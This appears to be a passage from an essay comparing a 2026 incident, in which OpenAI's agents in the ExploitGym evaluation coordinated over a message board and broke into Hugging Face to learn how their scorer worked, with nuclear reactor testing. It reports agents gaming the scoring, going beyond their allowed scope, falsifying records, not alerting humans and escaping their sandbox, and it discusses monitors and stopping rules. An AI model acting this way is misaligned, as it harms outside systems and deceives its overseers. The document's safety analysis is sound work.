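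The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model.

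The trouble started with impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without using the flaws. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed.

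OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that about 60 focused mainly on the scorer and about 30 on solutions or other agents' work. The two aims overlapped, and METR had no time to check the classification closely.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. A few refused to take part. One blocked a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. Yet more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours joined the attack. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

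Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, almost a week before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done.

METR acknowledges limits to its inquiry. OpenAI set the dates METR could cover and could remove confidential material from the report. The training that produced the behaviour was out of scope. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. The size of the message board is therefore better established than the agents' motives.

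In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. It also calculated that its current monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result may not show how well the monitors would detect a different one. Similarly, LOFT's analysts found settings that reproduced one experiment but then failed to predict the next.

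### How far it resembles Chernobyl

The staff at Chernobyl and at OpenAI both misjudged the kind of test they were running. The Chernobyl staff treated their test as electrical work, and OpenAI called ExploitGym routine testing even though the company had removed safeguards from models built to be persistent.

Warnings also failed to reach the people who needed them. Chernobyl's operating instructions never mentioned the known fault in the control rods. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in May, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym in June. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know of the board or understand its importance. They closed the security hole and restarted the tests without asking why the agents had been working together. Chernobyl's staff similarly raised the power again after it had collapsed.

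The differences are at least as important as the similarities. Thirty people died within weeks of the Chernobyl accident, while nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. OpenAI also had days to respond, rather than the seconds Chernobyl's operators had. Stopping the agents worked, whereas the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl made the accident worse. Activity on the board had already dropped sharply after many agents stopped on 12 July.

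ExploitGym also differed from the Chernobyl test in purpose, because OpenAI was deliberately measuring a dangerous ability, while Chernobyl's staff were not trying to learn anything about the reactor. In that respect ExploitGym was more like SPERT-I, but it had no buffer comparable to the half mile of desert around that reactor.

The public also got a fuller account much sooner than it did after Chernobyl. The IAEA took six years to correct the account it had accepted from Soviet officials. OpenAI disclosed the warnings it had missed within six weeks and let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, though it controlled what those outsiders could publish.

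### Where reactor methods do not transfer

A test rig with 1/48 of a reactor's volume is useful because both obey the same equations for mass and energy. Developers can also predict some properties of large AI models from smaller ones. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text on average. It also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. No theory gives the size at which a model will learn to break into a network.

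The number of agents matters as well as the size of the model. METR thought the group had achieved things that even a very long-running agent probably could not have done alone. Numbers would matter even without cooperation. Suppose that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A trial with 100 agents would have a 99% chance of showing no escapes. With 20,000 agents, the chance of at least one is

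1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

and that agent could tell the others. OpenAI launched tens of thousands. A reactor's cooling pipe may break, but nothing in the reactor is looking for the weakest pipe.

A reactor also cannot recognise a test. Apart from small disturbances by the instruments, fuel heats up the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Jackson and colleagues list "evaluation awareness" among the concerns their workshop raised, because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. The usual fear is that it will behave better and hide a danger. At OpenAI, the agents knew that they were being scored, and a mistaken belief about the scoring led them to behave worse. About 7% of the agent records METR examined also contained falsified entries. These trials were small and obvious, but engineers who worried about LOFT's thermocouples never had to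 consider deliberate falsification.

AI also lacks an agreed unit of hazard. Before the last SPERT-I tests, Spano and Miller could compare a calculated radiation dose with a limit. AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker, which Jackson and colleagues consider too vague to enforce consistently. California's law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but there is no accepted way to calculate such harm from a test score.

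This makes it hard to tell when a model has passed a capability threshold. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said only that its next models, known as Astra, might have such abilities. A threshold offers little protection if a company learns from an accident that its model has passed it.

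Finally, software has no remote test site. Distance protected the Idaho crews because radioactive material thins out as it spreads and decays. A stolen password works just as well from anywhere, and software can copy itself without weakening. The nearest equivalent to a remote site is a computer with no connection to anything else, but agents often need outside software to do the task, and at OpenAI the service that supplied it became the escape route.

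### Is nuclear practice the wrong model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology used throughout the economy. They add that private companies develop AI quickly, that software is harder to track than uranium, and that people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Much of this criticism targets proposals for treaties or an international inspectorate. Hatz describes work on domestic safety regulation, the part of the literature closest to reactor testing, as newer and fairly optimistic.

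Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. It can provide concepts, help people avoid past mistakes and make ambitious policies easier to discuss, and Hatz counts finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as useful too. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that any particular nuclear rule would work for AI. By this standard, almost any finding would also make the analogy useful.

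A more practical objection is that nuclear-style review would be too slow. Reactors take years to build and run for decades, but developers replace AI models within months. A long approval process could keep a company from learning what its model can do while less careful rivals catch up. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach similar hacking ability soon. After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for giving every defender broad access to AI, which tight licensing would make difficult.

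The objection is stronger against copying the whole system of reactor licensing than against reviewing the most dangerous tests. American plant owners can approve ordinary tests themselves, and the AEC let engineers blow up BORAX-I and SPERT-I once they had limited the possible harm. Skipping the precautions also causes delay. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, moved staff to safety work and shut down the research model.

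How much review is justified depends on how bad the next accident could be. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Nobody can yet estimate how likely that is, but early reactor accidents such as those at NRX and EBR-I show the value of learning from failures while they are still small.

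### Precautions that do not depend on the physics

Spano and Miller kept the SPERT-I crew safe by assuming that the core would be destroyed, though they didn't know how. The equivalent for AI is to assume that the agents will escape their sandbox and to decide beforehand what they could reach from there. Under its new security plan, OpenAI assumes that any single program, service or computer may fail, and puts two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. The possible damage is harder to bound for AI than it was for SPERT-I, where the amount of fuel limited the release. How much harm escaped agents can do depends partly on whether strangers have left passwords exposed.

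If a test requires removing a protection, another should replace it. EBR-II's operators bypassed two automatic trips but added a special scram. OpenAI had to turn off its filters because they would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. It could still have used monitors, which can watch an agent's reasoning without interfering. OpenAI already used them on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It now requires them for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Monitors may become less reliable if agents learn to disguise their reasoning. In July, the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning.

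Tests also need stopping rules that staff agree on before the test begins. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew that agents were using the software store as a message board and still let the run continue. Under the new rules for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly makes staff justify continuing rather than pausing, but it applies only to alerts that someone has classed as severe. The company is therefore drawing up a list of triggers that includes unauthorised cooperation between agents, much as EBR-II's procedures listed temperature limits.

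Even a careful series of tests can cross a threshold, as SPERT-I did between its second-last and last destructive tests. On 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, more than 90% were. The research model's agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Developers could raise the number of agents, their working time and their access to shared services separately, in small steps, and look for sudden changes after each step. From 7 July, OpenAI instead launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days, using a store it had rebuilt the day before.
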